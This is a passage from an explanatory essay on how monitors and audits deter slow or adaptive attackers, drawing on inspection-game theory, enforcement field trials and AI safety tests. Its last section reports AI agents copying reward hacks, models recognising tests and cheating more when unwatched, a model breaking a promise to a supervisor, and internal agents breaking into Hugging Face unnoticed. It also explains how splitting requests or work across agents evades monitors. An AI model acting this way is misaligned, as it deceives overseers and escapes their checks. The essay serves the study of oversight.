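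Repeated audits also increase the risk of accusing an honest firm. When Burnat and Davidson added ordinary sampling error to honest reports, four audits led to at least one false accusation in 17% to 20% of runs. A stricter rule that adjusts for the number of audits reduced this to 6.5% or less. But under the three-round schedule, it delayed detection from 2.7 rounds to 4.2 for firms that pick the highest of five estimates.

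The data are synthetic, and Burnat and Davidson chose several of the values to make the loopholes appear. Their benchmark has no payoffs, and they don't solve for an equilibrium. Detection has no consequences, so a firm flagged by the auditor continues with its strategy. The results show which policies can detect particular kinds of misreporting, but not what a real firm would choose to do.

### Known noise and fixed strategies

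The plutonium model, the control-system experiments and the audit benchmark all give the monitor good information about normal variation. The 1985 plutonium tests use the exact sizes of the errors and the correlations between them. In the control-system experiments, Urbina and colleagues could measure false alarms during hours without an attack. In the audit benchmark, the simulated auditor learns the true score.

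Mistakes about the noise can lead a monitor to set the wrong threshold. If the plutonium inspectors wrongly believed that the instruments were recalibrated after every balance, they would set the threshold for the total at 34 kg, and an honest plant would exceed it 41% of the time instead of 5%. Porter and colleagues note that the common assumption that successive errors are independent also leads to wrong estimates of the false-alarm rate. If a monitor estimates the noise from past data collected while a slow attacker was already at work, it will treat the theft as normal.

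All three studies also restrict how the two sides respond to each other. The plutonium thief and the firm follow fixed plans. Urbina and colleagues let the attacker adapt to each threshold, but the monitor doesn't change the test in response. The studies are useful checks of individual detectors, and their results agree with the theory about the value of memory and secret audit dates. They don't test the √γ limit on harm, because the plutonium model and the audit benchmark end after a fixed number of periods, and the attacker in the control-system experiments never triggers an alarm, so the alarm doesn't limit the total harm.

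Adding payoffs could change which strategies matter. With four secret audits in 12 rounds, a firm that plans a single exaggeration has a one-in-three chance of being caught. A penalty of more than twice the gain would deter the firm, by the formula for the one-round inspection game, even though the firm would usually escape detection.

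## What experiments and records of human enforcement show

In the models, penalties and audits deter an attacker because both sides calculate well, but people may not. It seems especially doubtful that they would behave as the one-round inspection game predicts, with a heavier penalty leading the monitor to inspect less and leaving the violation rate unchanged.

### Fines and bonuses in the laboratory

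Rauhut (2009), in *Higher Punishment, Less Control?*, tested this prediction in an experiment with real players. The punishment affected only the offender's payoffs, as the prediction requires. As predicted, the inspectors inspected less when the punishment was heavier.

Offenders fit the theory less well. In *Punishment Deters Crime Because Humans Are Bounded in Their Strategic Decision-Making*, Rauhut and Junker (2009) based the claim in the title on two laboratory experiments. To ignore a heavier punishment, an offender has to realize that inspectors will respond to it by inspecting less. Someone who doesn't think that far ahead sees only the heavier punishment and offends less. In the grocer's case, theft would then fall below the equilibrium rate of 10% of nights, at least for a while.

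A second experiment, reported in *Encouraging Compliance* (Nosenzo, Offerman and colleagues, 2014), had workers choose between high and low effort in each round while employers decided whether to pay for an inspection. Fines reduced shirking. This result is often read as further evidence that fines work, but the standard theory also predicts it if the employer keeps the fine, as the Munich transport company does.

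Suppose a worker earns 10 unless an inspection finds shirking, and an inspection costs the employer 4. The employer is indifferent between inspecting and not inspecting when the worker shirks 40% of the time. If a shirker must also pay the employer a fine of 6, each catch is worth 16 to the employer, and the equilibrium rate of shirking drops to 4/16 = 25%. If the employer instead pays a bonus of 6 to every worker whom an inspection finds working, inspections become more expensive, and the rate rises to 10/16 = 63%.

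The bonus is therefore the better test. By the standard theory, it should encourage shirking. It should encourage work if people simply do more of whatever pays them more, which *Inducing Good Behavior* (2010), an earlier version of the study, calls an own-payoff effect. *Bankers, beware*, a briefing by Nosenzo and colleagues, reports that bonuses did not make people work harder. Players who looked only at their own payoffs would have worked harder. The briefing also reports that workers and employers together earned 19% more with fines than with bonuses, although introducing fines left the workers worse off.

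Real monitors often inspect more closely after a violation. In *An Experimental Study of Compliance and Leverage in Auditing and Regulatory Enforcement*, Cason and Gangadharan (2006) tested Harrington's 1988 model of this practice, a proposed explanation for why many people comply even though inspections are rare. Participants moved between two groups with different inspection rates and fines, depending on what earlier inspections found.

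An invented example shows how the threat of being moved to a stricter inspection group can replace a large fine. Complying costs a firm 1 per period. In the lenient group, the regulator inspects 10% of the time and moves violators to the strict group without fining them. In the strict group, it inspects half the time, fines violators 1.5, and returns any firm that passes to the lenient group. The expected fine for violating there is 0.75 per period, which by itself is too small to make compliance worthwhile. But a firm that always violates stays in the strict group and pays an average of 0.75 every period. If it complies there instead, it returns to the lenient group after two periods on average and can then violate for about ten periods before it is caught again. This costs only 2 in every 12 periods, so the firm chooses it and complies a sixth of the time.

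In the model, such a firm switches completely between violating in one group and complying in the other. Cason and Gangadharan found that real compliance changed less sharply, and explained the difference with a simple model of limited rationality. In theory, the grocer can stop all theft by committing to search on 21% of nights instead of 20%. But if thieves respond gradually, the extra percentage point will stop only some of them, and the grocer needs a wider margin.

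### Police checkpoints in Rajasthan

Laboratory players risk some of their earnings from the session, whereas drunk drivers in the Indian state of Rajasthan risked a fine of about $50 and the temporary loss of their vehicle. *The Efficient Deployment of Police Resources* (Banerjee, Duflo and colleagues, 2024) reports a randomised trial of checkpoints run with the state's police in 2010 and 2011. The trial covered 223 police stations, 76 of which served as controls. Drunk drivers faced little enforcement before the trial. Surveyors who visited control areas on 925 nights saw police running a checkpoint on only seven.

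Each police chief first named the three best places to catch drunk drivers. At 75 stations, officers were supposed to set up every checkpoint at the best place, on the best day of the week. At another 72, they rotated among the three places on random days. Stations ran one to three checkpoints a week, from 7 to 10 p.m., for one to three months. Officers carried out about 63% of the planned checkpoints.

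Over the campaign and the next 90 days, night accidents fell by 17% and night deaths by 25% on average across both kinds of checkpoint. The paper's abstract gives these figures for rotating checkpoints alone, but its results section gives them as the overall effect. The table shows the two kinds separately, but only for checkpoints run by the stations' own officers. Teams from a reserve force ran the rest, with no significant difference in accidents or deaths.

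| Checkpoints | Change in night accidents | Change in night deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Rotating among three places | −35% | −36% |
| Fixed at the best place | −8% (not significant) | −22% (not significant) |

The 35% drop is about one fewer night accident per station every three months. The advantage over fixed checkpoints is statistically significant for accidents but not for deaths. Fixed checkpoints may also have reduced night accidents somewhat, since the published standard error is consistent with anything from a 31% fall to a 15% rise.

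Drivers seem to have learned where the fixed checkpoints were. Officers there caught 0.10 fewer drunk drivers a night with each further week of checking, when the average across all checkpoints was 1.26 a night. At rotating checkpoints, the weekly decline was only 0.01. Officers at rotating checkpoints also caught slightly more drunk drivers overall, despite spending two thirds of their time at places the police considered less productive, though this difference could be due to chance.

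Not every driver moved to the next road. After the campaign, police ran one last check at the second-best place in each area. Where earlier checkpoints had rotated, they caught 63% fewer drunk drivers than in control areas. They caught about 32% fewer even where all earlier checkpoints had been on the first road, though that estimate is less certain. Banerjee and colleagues explain this with a model in which a driver who meets a checkpoint on one road also becomes wary of others. They estimate that drivers initially expected a campaign to bring a checkpoint to the second road on 12% of nights but to the third on only 6%. In the model, drivers therefore avoided the second road but tried the third, and soon learned whether it was safe.

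The best policy in this model also depends on what drivers expect. With 20 checkpoints to use over 120 days, police facing these drivers should spread them over 100 days and put only 40% on the main road, which would cut drunk driving by 67%. If drivers already had accurate beliefs about such campaigns, the best plan would be a 20-day crackdown with 90% of the checkpoints on the main road, with a predicted reduction of 97%. The short crackdown works because drivers who encounter it know that it will probably continue and that they could also be stopped on other roads.

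This agrees with the theory that random crackdowns can be good policy, but the 97% is an extrapolation to drivers nobody has observed. The model's estimate of how much drivers dislike meeting a checkpoint is also imprecise, with a standard error almost as large as the estimate. The comparison between fixed and rotating checkpoints doesn't depend on the model and is much stronger evidence.

### Pollution inspections in Gujarat

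Randomness worked on Rajasthan's roads, but a trial at factories in the state of Gujarat found only a slight improvement. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2018) ran the trial with the state's pollution regulator and reported it in *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*. The sample was 960 highly polluting plants, according to a summary of the same title by J-PAL, a research network that runs such trials. The researchers randomly chose 481 plants for extra inspections and left 479 for comparison.

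Each treated plant received a guaranteed inspection in the first quarter of the year and had a 66% chance of another in each later quarter, or about three a year. The regulator could not choose which treated plants received these visits. The treated plants were inspected more than twice as often as the other group, yet they complied only slightly more.

Duflo and colleagues suspected that the random inspections were poorly targeted, because they found fewer extreme violators than the inspections the regulator chose itself. They built a model in which the regulator sees a rough signal of each plant's pollution and inspects where it expects to reduce pollution most. They estimated that half the plants would normally receive less than one inspection a year, while the plants that looked dirtiest might receive ten. In simulations, inspections targeted this way reduced pollution three times as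 much as the same number of random ones.

The trial compared plants with and without extra random inspections. The factor of three comes from the model rather than the trial, so it is less certain than the finding that the random inspections achieved little. Duflo and colleagues also conclude that the regulator's information was poor and that better monitoring would reduce emissions further.

The two trials conflict less than they seem to. Rajasthan's rotating checkpoints were targeted too, because police chiefs had picked the three most promising places and chance decided only which one to use on a given night. In Gujarat, random assignment sent inspectors to plants the regulator had good reason to skip. The offenders' options also differ. A drunk driver can avoid a known checkpoint by taking another road the same evening, but a factory can't move, so a regulator can inspect the same dirty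 plant repeatedly without driving the pollution elsewhere.

Together, the trials support using information to decide whom or where to inspect, and chance to decide when. This is close to the result from tax auditing, where the cheapest policy is to audit people in the suspicious group at random.

A slow attacker weakens the case for targeting, because the attacker tries to keep the signal low. Targeting worked in Gujarat because even a regulator with poor information could identify the dirtiest plants to some extent. A plant that managed to look clean there would join the half that inspectors visited less than once a year. Neither trial included offenders who deliberately slowed down to stay below an alarm threshold.

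### Deposits just under $10,000

Such offenders appear in the records of American banks. Under the Bank Secrecy Act of 1970, banks must report any cash transaction above $10,000 to the government. The rule is a single-reading test with a public threshold and no measurement error. Someone who deposits $9,900 on each of 250 working days can put almost $2.5 million into an account without any one deposit triggering a report.

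The law responds in two ways, as TIGTA's *Criminal Investigation Enforced Structuring Laws Primarily Against Legal Source Funds* (2017) explains. TIGTA is the inspector general who oversees the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax authority. First, banks must add up transactions made on the same day, so two deposits of $6,000 lead to a report. The total resets every night, so a depositor can avoid the report by waiting until morning to make the second deposit.

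The other response is to make the splitting itself a crime, called structuring. The government must show that a person split transactions, knew that banks had to report large ones, and meant to avoid the report. In 1994, the Supreme Court ruled that the government also had to prove the person knew that splitting was illegal. Congress then ended that requirement by removing the word "willfully" from the law. Structuring is a crime even if the money doesn't come from one, and the government can seize the money.

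Outlawing the evasion closes the gap left by the daily total, because no deposit is too small to count as part of a pattern. But investigators then have to establish intent, which a bank statement doesn't show directly. TIGTA reviewed a random sample of cases from fiscal years 2012 to 2014 in which IRS investigators had seized assets mainly for structuring. Auditors could determine the source of the money in 278 cases. In 252 of them, or 91%, the money was lawful and auditors found no other illegal activity. The IRS established tax violations in 21 of those 252 cases. In the other 231, the owners lost a total of $17.1 million.

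Investigators relied mainly on the pattern of transactions. Of the 235 case files with enough detail, 89% listed transactions between $9,000 and $10,000, and 86% listed transactions on consecutive days. Only six files contained an interview with the owner before the seizure. When investigators talked to owners, 54 out of 229 gave explanations that TIGTA considered reasonable, such as an insurance policy that restricted how much cash they could handle. In 43 of those cases, TIGTA found no evidence that anyone had considered the explanation.

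The 91% is a false-alarm rate only with respect to the law's purpose, which was to find drug money, tax evasion and other serious crimes. Many of the owners had still broken the law against structuring. In 141 of the 229 interviews, or 62%, the owner both knew about the reporting rule and admitted keeping transactions below $10,000 on purpose. Some told investigators they wanted to avoid paperwork, and others said a bank employee had advised them to stay below the limit.

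The monitor's incentives may have contributed. TIGTA suggests that some prosecutors' offices encouraged "quick hits", in which the government seized money soon after spotting a pattern and then negotiated a settlement. Federal, state and local agencies that helped with a case could ask for up to 80% of the proceeds. By September 2015, they had been promised $25.3 million of the $57.5 million forfeited. In the Munich model, a monitor that keeps the fines has more reason to catch offenders. In these cases it also had a reason to prefer offenders who were easy to catch, even if they did little harm.

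In October 2014, the IRS stopped pursuing seizures of lawfully earned money except in special circumstances. Investigations with civil seizures for structuring fell from 171 in fiscal year 2014 to 22 in fiscal year 2015. The IRS later invited owners to apply for their money back, but it disputed TIGTA's emphasis on lawful sources because the law doesn't distinguish between lawful and unlawful sources.

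### The missing plutonium at Tokai

A record can also look like slow theft when nobody has stolen anything. In January 2003, the Japanese government announced that the Tokai reprocessing plant, which separates plutonium from used reactor fuel, had extracted 206 kg less plutonium than expected since it opened in 1977 (The Japan Times, *Plutonium extracted from spent fuel is 206 kg short*, 2003). Dawn, a Pakistani newspaper, reported that the plant had extracted 6,890 kg in all and that the missing amount was enough for 25 bombs.

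The gap averages about 8 kg a year over roughly 25 years. That is 3% of the plant's average output and the amount international inspectors treat as enough for one bomb. The plant could have passed a yearly check with a realistic allowance for error every year while the total gap grew to 206 kg. *Japan's Separated Plutonium Inventory*, published by CNIC, a Japanese group critical of nuclear power, notes that in plutonium accounts generally, a discrepancy of less than a bomb's worth in any one year may add up to more than that over several years.

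The government denied from the start that anyone had removed plutonium, and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear plants worldwide, agreed. The agency said the plant had not adequately measured the material it sent to waste storage, according to UN News' *Nuclear material in Japan incorrectly measured in past, IAEA confirms*. In April, the science ministry blamed a calculation error and the difficulty of estimating how much plutonium a reactor produces, according to The Japan Times' *Tokai plutonium removal figures revised* (2003). The revised calculation left 59 kg unexplained, still enough for about seven bombs.

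These explanations involve persistent errors, such as underestimating the plutonium in the waste every year or overestimating it in the incoming fuel. As in the theory of material accounting, no statistical test of the balances could have distinguished such errors from a constant theft of the same size.

The IAEA's confidence therefore had to rest on other evidence. It had inspected the plant since 1977 and in 1996 agreed with Japan to take random samples of the liquid waste in the storage tanks. It expected the corrected figures to match its own measurements. Sampling the tanks shows whether the missing plutonium is in the waste, which the balances can't show. But the agreement came 19 years after the plant opened, and someone who had been taking 8 kg a year would by then have had about 150 kg.

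### Offenders who leave no record

The files on structuring describe people whom investigators noticed, many of whom were not very good at avoiding notice. In 37% of the 235 files, same-day transactions added up to more than $10,000, so the bank filed a report anyway. In 29%, the owner also made single transactions above the limit. Someone who deposited irregular amounts of around $3,000 at several banks would be much less likely to appear in such a sample, so the files can't be used to estimate how many people do this.

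The coffee example shows how strong this selection can be. Suppose 100 thieves take 1 kg a night and another 100 take 0.01 kg, and each plans to steal 100 kg. With the threshold test alone, the grocer catches nearly all the fast thieves but only about 10 of the slow ones. About 91% of the thieves in the grocer's records are then fast, although fast thieves are only half of the total. The 90 slow thieves who escape take 9,000 kg, and none of it appears in the records as theft. If the grocer used these records to choose the allowance k, the test would become even better suited to catching fast thieves.

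Even a simple count of catches is ambiguous. *Black Sheep or Scapegoats?* models an authority that sees how many offenders its agent catches, but not how hard the agent looks or how many people offend. If 100 people offend and the agent checks 10% of them, it catches ten. If checking half of all potential offenders reduces the number of offenders to 20, the agent again catches ten. The authority can't tell these outcomes apart, so it can't make the agent check more people. In this model, a heavier punishment can weaken deterrence because it reduces how much monitoring the authority can get the agent to do.

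In Rajasthan, catches at the fixed checkpoints fell week after week, but night accidents in those areas showed no clear decline. The falling catches alone could have misled a police chief into thinking that fewer people were driving drunk. Banerjee and colleagues could see the discrepancy because they measured accidents, which police would record whether or not they caught any drunk drivers.

Random checks are another way around the problem. Gujarat's random inspections did little to reduce pollution, but they showed what inspectors find when they don't choose the plants themselves. The US tax authority similarly used random audits to keep its scoring formula up to date. If a grocer searches 1,000 randomly chosen employees and finds nothing, it can be 95% confident that less than 0.3% of employees are stealing, assuming a search always finds the theft. If a search finds a slow thief only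 one time in ten, the same result is consistent with as many as 3% of employees stealing.

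## What tests on AI systems show

Researchers can put an AI agent in the same situation thousands of times and change one detail at a time, which police can't do with drunk drivers. They can also record everything the agent does, so they see the violations that a monitor misses. But most of these tests measure whether an agent breaks a rule, while the theory of slow attackers is about how much an attacker takes and how fast.

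### What an AI monitor scores

According to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a company can monitor an AI system's hardware, its users' behaviour, the text going in and out, the computations inside the model, and the chain of thought, which is the reasoning that many models write down before they answer. When something looks wrong, the company can log it, block it, flag it or shut the system down.

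The monitor is often another AI model that scores how suspicious each item looks. An item may be one message, one action (such as running a command) or the whole history of a user or agent. A monitor that scores messages one by one is a single-reading test, so it can miss a harmful request split across several messages. Bengio and colleagues note that users can sometimes get harmful outputs by breaking a request into smaller steps. A monitor that scores the whole history can assess the steps together if its records link them to the same user.

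As in a shop, the number of false alarms staff can handle limits how low the threshold can be. Suppose an agent takes 1,000 actions a day. The company runs the monitor on actions it knows to be harmless and sets the threshold at the score that only one in 10,000 of them exceeds. One honest agent then causes a false alarm about every ten days, so γ for that agent is about ten days. With 1,000 agents, staff face 100 false alarms a day. If they have time for only ten, the company has to raise the threshold until only one harmless action in 100,000 exceeds it.

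A running total of these scores works well only if the monitor's mistakes partly cancel out. An AI monitor will probably misjudge the same kind of action in the same way each time, as a badly calibrated scale does. An attacker who finds a harmful action that the monitor scores as harmless can repeat it without raising the total. In nuclear accounting, the remedy was to check the instruments against independent ones. Here, that would mean having a person or a different model check some of the same actions.

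### Ten attempts

Tests against attackers who adapt to a safeguard often count how many succeed within a fixed number of attempts. According to a November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio et al., 2025), sophisticated attackers got past safeguards about half the time when they had ten attempts. The update also includes developers' own figures for prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in text that an AI system will read. For major models released between May 2024 and August 2025, the success rate within ten attempts fell but remained relatively high. Newer models may resist these attacks better.

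These figures leave out what a failed attempt costs the attacker. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, a 50% success rate in ten attempts would mean about 6.7% per attempt, and an attacker with 100 attempts would almost certainly succeed. But if each failure carried a 20% chance that the company would close the attacker's account, the attacker would succeed before losing the account only 26% of the time. If every failure closed the account, the figure would be 6.7%. These numbers are only illustrative, because real attackers learn from their failures and may open new accounts. Still, a weak safeguard can protect much better when someone follows up on the attempts it blocks.

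### A solver and an auditor trained together

*AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* turns the inspection game into a training method. A solver model answers questions, and an auditor model decides whether to have each answer checked. The solver gets extra reward, Ω, for a bad answer, because ordinary training can favour a confident guess over an admission of uncertainty. If an audit exposes the bad answer, the solver loses D. The auditor gains B for each bad answer it catches and loses c for each audit, plus a further w if the answer was good.

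In equilibrium, the two rates are

share of bad answers = (c + w)/(B + w)

audit rate = Ω/D.

When w = 0, the first formula reduces to c/B, the grocer's theft rate. With B = 10, c = 1, w = 1, Ω = 1 and D = 5, 18% of answers are bad and the auditor checks 20% of all answers. As in the one-round game, doubling D halves the audit rate but doesn't change the share of bad answers.

Models in training adjust gradually, and in general they don't settle at this equilibrium. While the solver gives good answers, audits only cost the auditor money, so it learns to stop auditing. The solver then learns to guess, which makes audits worthwhile again, and the cycle repeats. The person training the models would like good answers without audits, but that is not an equilibrium if guessing brings any extra reward.

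The paper's solution is to keep changing the rewards. The trainer assigns a value to each outcome: 1 for a correct answer that the auditor leaves alone, 0.5 for an error it catches, 0.1 if the solver declines to answer, −0.3 for a false accusation and −1 for an error that nobody catches. A controller then picks one of eight reward tables, trains the solver and the auditor with it for a while, measures the average value of the outcomes on fresh problems, and picks again. Each time, it draws a random score for every table, centred on that table's past results, and picks the table with the highest score. The scores vary more for tables it has tried less, so it keeps testing those while mostly using the successful ones. Recent results count for more because the models keep changing.

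In the main experiment, both players were copies of Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, a small programming model from Alibaba. One player, the solver, wrote a program or declined. The other, the auditor, wrote one test meant to expose a fault or let the program pass. At the start, the solver gave wrong answers to 61.9% of the validation problems. The table shows this rate after 80 rounds of training.

| Training method | Wrong answers, as a share of all samples |
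|---|---|
| Solver and auditor, changing rewards | 28.6% |
| Solver and auditor, fixed default rewards | 59.8% |
| Solver and auditor, fixed rewards for right or wrong | 60.8% |
| Solver alone | 62.2% |

Changing the rewards cut wrong answers by 52% compared with the best alternative. Much of the improvement came from the solver declining to answer, and it mostly declined problems it would have got wrong. When forced to answer every problem, it failed on 86% of those it would otherwise have declined, compared with 58% of all problems.

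The gain carried over only partly to LiveCodeBench, a separate set of programming problems. The solver gave wrong answers 57% of the time, compared with 84% for the solver trained with fixed right-or-wrong rewards. But it declined to answer so often that it solved fewer problems overall, and it did worse than the original model on the trainer's scale of values.

The run with the default rewards is the clearest evidence for the inspection game, because its auditor almost entirely stopped auditing. Midway through training, it let 99.7% of answers pass. According to the paper, auditing was no longer worthwhile once correct programs became common. This can't be the whole explanation, since about 60% of the solver's answers to the validation problems were still wrong at the end. The auditor's tests may also have been bad at exposing faults, in which case auditing wouldn't have been worthwhile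 even when most programs were faulty.

The researchers ran each training method only once, so luck may account for part of the differences. They could also run every program against the benchmark's own tests, so the controller always learned which answers were wrong. For questions without such a check, the paper proposes random review. A judge, who may be a person, looks at every answer the auditor flags and at a random share of the others. The draw happens after the solver has answered and the auditor has decided, and neither sees it. If the judge finds an error the auditor let pass, both the solver and the auditor can lose reward, so the auditor can't gain by keeping quiet.

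Random review preserves some deterrence even if the auditor fails completely. Suppose the judge reviews 5% of the unflagged answers, and condemns 90% of the bad answers and 10% of the good ones it reviews. If the auditor flags 60% of bad answers and 10% of good ones, the paper's formula implies that D must be at least 1.8 times Ω to deter bad answers. If the auditor flags nothing, D must be at least 25 times Ω. The experiments did not include random review, so its effect on real models is untested.

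A penalty in training also differs from a fine because it changes the attacker instead of threatening it. In this paper, an incentive is whatever makes a behaviour more likely through training, whether or not the model reasons about rewards. Idowu and colleagues describe a simple case from a 2024 study by Chica and colleagues, in which pricing programs learned by trial and error to keep prices high together. A large enough penalty for charging more than the market average brought this collusion close to zero. The penalty was automatic, so there was no auditor who could lose interest. However, training against a monitor has a risk that fines don't. Bengio and colleagues warn that a monitor can become unreliable if developers use its scores to train the system being monitored.

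### Cheating that spreads after detection

Most companies don't retrain an agent each time it breaks a rule. They reject the work and carry on, and other agents may see what happened. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) tested how agents respond in 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents. Each agent got a programming problem with one faulty test, which no correct program could pass. Agents were instructed not to write code just to satisfy the test, and to report a task that they couldn't complete.

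Most of the agents used gpt-5.6-luna, an OpenAI model. When they worked alone, 7% of them cheated. In teams, agents could read a shared record of their teammates' work. When the record showed a cheat that the system had accepted, 94% cheated too, compared with 4% when it showed only honest work.

Rejecting the cheat helped less than one might expect. The table combines results from three of the experiments, so small differences between its rows mean little.

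| What the agent saw in the record | Agents who cheated |
|---|---|
| A teammate's cheat, marked as accepted | 96% |
| The same, with a note that an audit had reversed this and penalised the teammate | 68% |
| A cheat judged by an AI reviewer, who rejected all but one of 172 | 34% |
| Nothing | 6% |

The AI reviewer detected cheating almost perfectly, but a third of the agents who saw its decisions still cheated. In Dilmé and Garrett's model of human offenders, a conviction deters others because it shows that the regulator is active. Similarly, fewer of Vaid's agents cheated when they learned of an audit than when they saw the cheat accepted. But the record also showed them a method that worked, and that a teammate had used it. Overall, agents who saw a cheat and its punishment cheated far more than agents who saw nothing.

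This is weak evidence against penalties, because the agents risked nothing by cheating. When the system accepted only work that passed the tests, it rejected honest programs too, since they failed the faulty test. An agent caught cheating was no worse off than an honest one, so the penalty in Becker's terms was zero. A better test of deterrence would take something away from agents that cheat, such as access to tools they need for later tasks.

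Even then, it is unclear whom to penalise. Idowu and colleagues point out that a developer can copy a penalised agent, or change it slightly, and bring it back with a clean record. It can also be hard to tell which of several cooperating agents caused the harm.

Announcing the acceptance rule had a large separate effect. Of 68 agents that worked alone and were told that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests, 30 cheated. In a comparison group of 68 team agents with an empty record and no such sentence, 4 did. Vaid argues that the agents took the sentence as permission, and many did cite acceptance in their written reasoning. The sentence also told them exactly what the system checked, which gave them a target, like the public $10,000 limit for bank deposits.

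Warnings from honest teammates worked better than rejection if they came early. With one cheater in the record and no warning, 61 of 80 agents cheated. One warning in the team's chat reduced this to 12, and two warnings reduced it to 2. But once the system had accepted the cheat, 82% of agents cheated despite a warning.

Early detection matters more when violations spread. In networks of 256 agents that each saw the work of six neighbours, the share of cheaters rose from 11% to 30% in three rounds. The usual formula for harm before detection would underestimate the harm here because it assumes a constant pace. When honest agents gave warnings, the share after three rounds was 12%. The spread had limits, since no agent in these networks cheated on a second problem.

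The choice of model made the largest difference. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 saw a cheat accepted in 84 cases and reported the faulty test every time. An equilibrium calculated for one model's payoffs may therefore be a poor predictor of another's behaviour.

### Models that recognise a test

A random audit deters only if the attacker can't tell which cases the monitor will examine. This condition is becoming harder to meet with AI systems. Bengio and colleagues report that models distinguish tests from real use more often than they did a year earlier. Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, found with OpenAI that models' reasoning about whether they are being tested increased while OpenAI trained o3 and later models. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that Chinese models went from almost no such awareness to nearly the level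 of American ones within months. One of them, Kimi K2.6, scored 60% on a measure of test awareness by the Singapore laboratory Neo Research, according to The Next Web's *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests*.

In the inspection game, an attacker who can recognise audits could be much harder to deter. Suppose the attacker gains 1 from an undetected violation and loses 4 from a caught one, so that auditing 20% of cases is enough to deter an attacker who can't recognise an audit. If the attacker recognises half of the audits and behaves well in those cases, only 11% of the remaining cases are audits, and the attacker gains on average by violating in them. The monitor would then have to audit a third of all cases to deter violations. If the attacker recognises 90% of the audits, the monitor would have to audit 71% of cases.

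False suspicion helps the monitor. Attackers who recognise half of the audits but also mistake half of the ordinary cases for audits are only guessing, so auditing 20% of cases is again enough to deter them. Attackers are harder to deter when they can tell audits from ordinary cases, and a model that often mentions tests may not be able to.

Recognising a test doesn't always change what a model does. In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) compared six models in OpenAI's safety tests and in similar situations in real use. All six did worse in the tests, whereas models that behave well only when watched would be expected to do better. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference. Telling it what the test was for improved the results if the information was correct and worsened them if it was wrong. The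 models seem to have misunderstood what they were supposed to do in the tests.

A newer model may behave more like a calculating attacker. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (2026), by the forum author peralice, describes a task that tempts a model to take a forbidden shortcut. Anthropic's Fable 5.2 took it in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a line saying the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line made little difference to the previous version, Fable 5.1, which took the shortcut in 57% of runs without it and 53% with it. The results come from a single task, and peralice calls them very tentative. If they hold up, an auditor whose tests are easy to recognise could underestimate this kind of cheating by a factor of about five.

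Models can also respond to what they believe the monitor rewards. *当AI学会“看人下菜碟”* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 钛媒体, describes an experiment by Apollo Research and OpenAI with a late training version of o3. The researchers trained one copy of the model on documents saying that the company's leaders valued honesty but the automatic grader rewarded finishing the task, even by lying. They trained a second copy on documents saying the reverse. Both copies then promised a supervisor not to edit a file that they had to edit to finish a task. The first copy broke its promise 87% of the time and the second 9%.

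Both copies mostly did what they thought the grader wanted, even against the leaders' wishes. This supports the assumption that a monitor can influence an AI system through the system's beliefs about rewards. It also means the system may behave badly wherever it believes nobody is grading.

One response is to make tests look more like real work. OpenAI's *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* describes tests that start from real user conversations, with identifying details removed, to put a new model in the kind of situation it would encounter after release. OpenAI also monitors its models during training and internal use, and uses auditing agents to look for misbehaviour, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026).

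Another response is to audit real work after the fact. If the monitor closely examines a random sample of yesterday's actions, the agent could not have known when it acted which ones would be picked. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* proposes a random review with this property. Because such an audit finds harm only after it has happened, a company still needs artificial tests before release for the most dangerous actions.

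### Attacks over many steps

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing internally broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to 钛媒体, OpenAI disclosed that the agents carried out more than 17,000 operations and that nobody noticed while it was happening. The agents were trying to get a high score on a test, and were not being misused by an outsider.

If each operation had independently had a one in 1,000 chance of raising an alarm, the chance of completing 17,000 of them unnoticed would have been about one in 24 million. For an even chance of going unnoticed, the risk per operation would have to be about one in 25,000. The number of operations doesn't show whether a monitor scored them without raising an alarm or never scored them at all. It also doesn't show how fast the attack went, because software can carry out thousands of operations very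 quickly.

Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks (2026) report in the AI safety newsletter *AISN #79* that OpenAI's agents communicated and worked together before the attack. Cooperation makes detection harder if each agent has its own monitor. When ten agents share the work equally, each goes at a tenth of the pace and, if errors follow a bell curve, leaves a hundredth of the evidence per day. Even a monitor that adds up the evidence from all ten gets a tenth of what a single agent doing all the work would leave. An attacker with more agents can therefore be hard to detect without being slow overall.

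None of these AI experiments measures how much a patient attacker can take. Vaid's agents either cheated on a task or didn't, and the solver gave one answer to each problem. The tests with ten attempts count successes regardless of how large they are or how long they take. Harris and colleagues came closer by measuring the time to an alarm, but none of their attackers was slow.

A direct test would give an agent a long job with many chances to take a small forbidden gain, and let it choose how much to take each time. The researchers would first use honest runs to set the false-alarm interval γ, then measure the agent's total gain up to the alarm. If the square-root law holds for AI monitors, quadrupling γ should about double the total that the best attacker can take. If the total quadruples instead, the monitor is probably tuned for a faster attacker than the one it faces.
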